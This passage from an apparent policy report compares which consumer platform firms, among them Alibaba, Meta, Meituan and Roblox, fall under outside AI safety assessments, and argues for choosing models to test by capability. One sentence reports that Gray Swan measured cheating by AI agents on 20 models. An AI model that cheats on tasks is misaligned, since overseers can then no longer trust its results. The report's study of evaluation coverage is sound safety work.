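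Meta's framework contains every element on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who graded the framework's quality, praised its analysis of threats and its newer provisions on loss of control, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also criticized its undisclosed thresholds and the board's lack of power over deployment. The strictest part of the Seoul commitments was the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and the reviewers found that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened its earlier pledge to pause.

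China's AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT, has a separate set of commitments. Alibaba and Tencent were among the 17 companies that signed them in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and support research on advanced risks. They do not have to publish thresholds or say when they would stop.

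CAICT has since tested nine Alibaba models, which is some evidence that the company followed through on testing, but METR's December 2025 count included no published framework from either company. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference". That is a little harsh, since a safety team can do good work without publishing a framework, but customers cannot hold a company to a promise that contains nothing measurable.

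### Which firms the checks cover

The table compares 13 consumer platform firms. "Yes" means the company was in the assessment, not that it did well. The last column combines two things because the same three companies did both.

| Firm | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Concordia's main findings, 2025 | CAICT, July 2025 | CNAS, 2026 | SemiAnalysis, 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Signed in Seoul and published a framework |
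|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tencent | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Naver | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Meituan | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| JD.com | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kuaishou | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
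| Xiaohongshu | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rakuten | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pinterest | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Roblox | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash in the Concordia column means that the main findings did not name the company's models. The platform tracked 15 developers, so it may still have tested models from some of these firms. CNAS, CAICT and SemiAnalysis study Chinese developers, so a dash in those columns means little for Amazon or Roblox.

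### Sensible priorities or a blind spot

Outside evaluators cannot examine every company. The Future of Life Institute already has to collect 333 sets of evidence, one for each of 37 indicators at nine companies, and these fill about 85 pages. Adding Meituan, Tencent, ByteDance and Roblox would mean 148 more sets, and the seven reviewers who would read them all have other jobs. METR's work inside companies is more demanding still, because each company has to agree to give it access. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, it makes sense to spend most of this effort on the developers with the strongest models.

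By the same reasoning, most of the empty rows are acceptable, because narrow models such as Pinterest Canvas and SIA have little need for these checks. Rakuten AI 3.0 is harder to judge, because the results of outside tests on DeepSeek's models may no longer apply after Rakuten's additional training.

Meituan's row shows a gap in the evaluators' coverage. They want to examine highly capable models, and LongCat-2.5 is one by Meituan's own scores. The omission was understandable in spring 2026, when Meituan was a minor developer, but lists based on a company's past reputation are slow to add new developers. Meituan went from its first model to LongCat-2.5 in little more than a year.

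Evaluators could fix this with little extra work by choosing which models to test as well as which companies. They could run automated tests on any open-weight model that scores close to the leaders on a few public benchmarks, and experts would need to examine only those with worrying results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, suggests that this is practical. The company has published reports on 78 models and keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It has measured safeguards against chemical weapons requests on 54 models, but cheating by agents on only 20, perhaps because agent tests take more work.

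Automated tests would be much less useful for Roblox. Its safeguards depend on age checks, filters, game labels and moderators, so a tester would have to try the features inside real games, using accounts of different ages. Organizations that review products for families are better suited to this than groups that study biological weapons. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested Meta's assistant with teen accounts in 2025 and judged its risk to teenagers unacceptable. A similar review of Roblox's AI features could measure how often a nine-year-old's account gets a weapon in a game that should not allow one, which none of the assessments in the table would cover.
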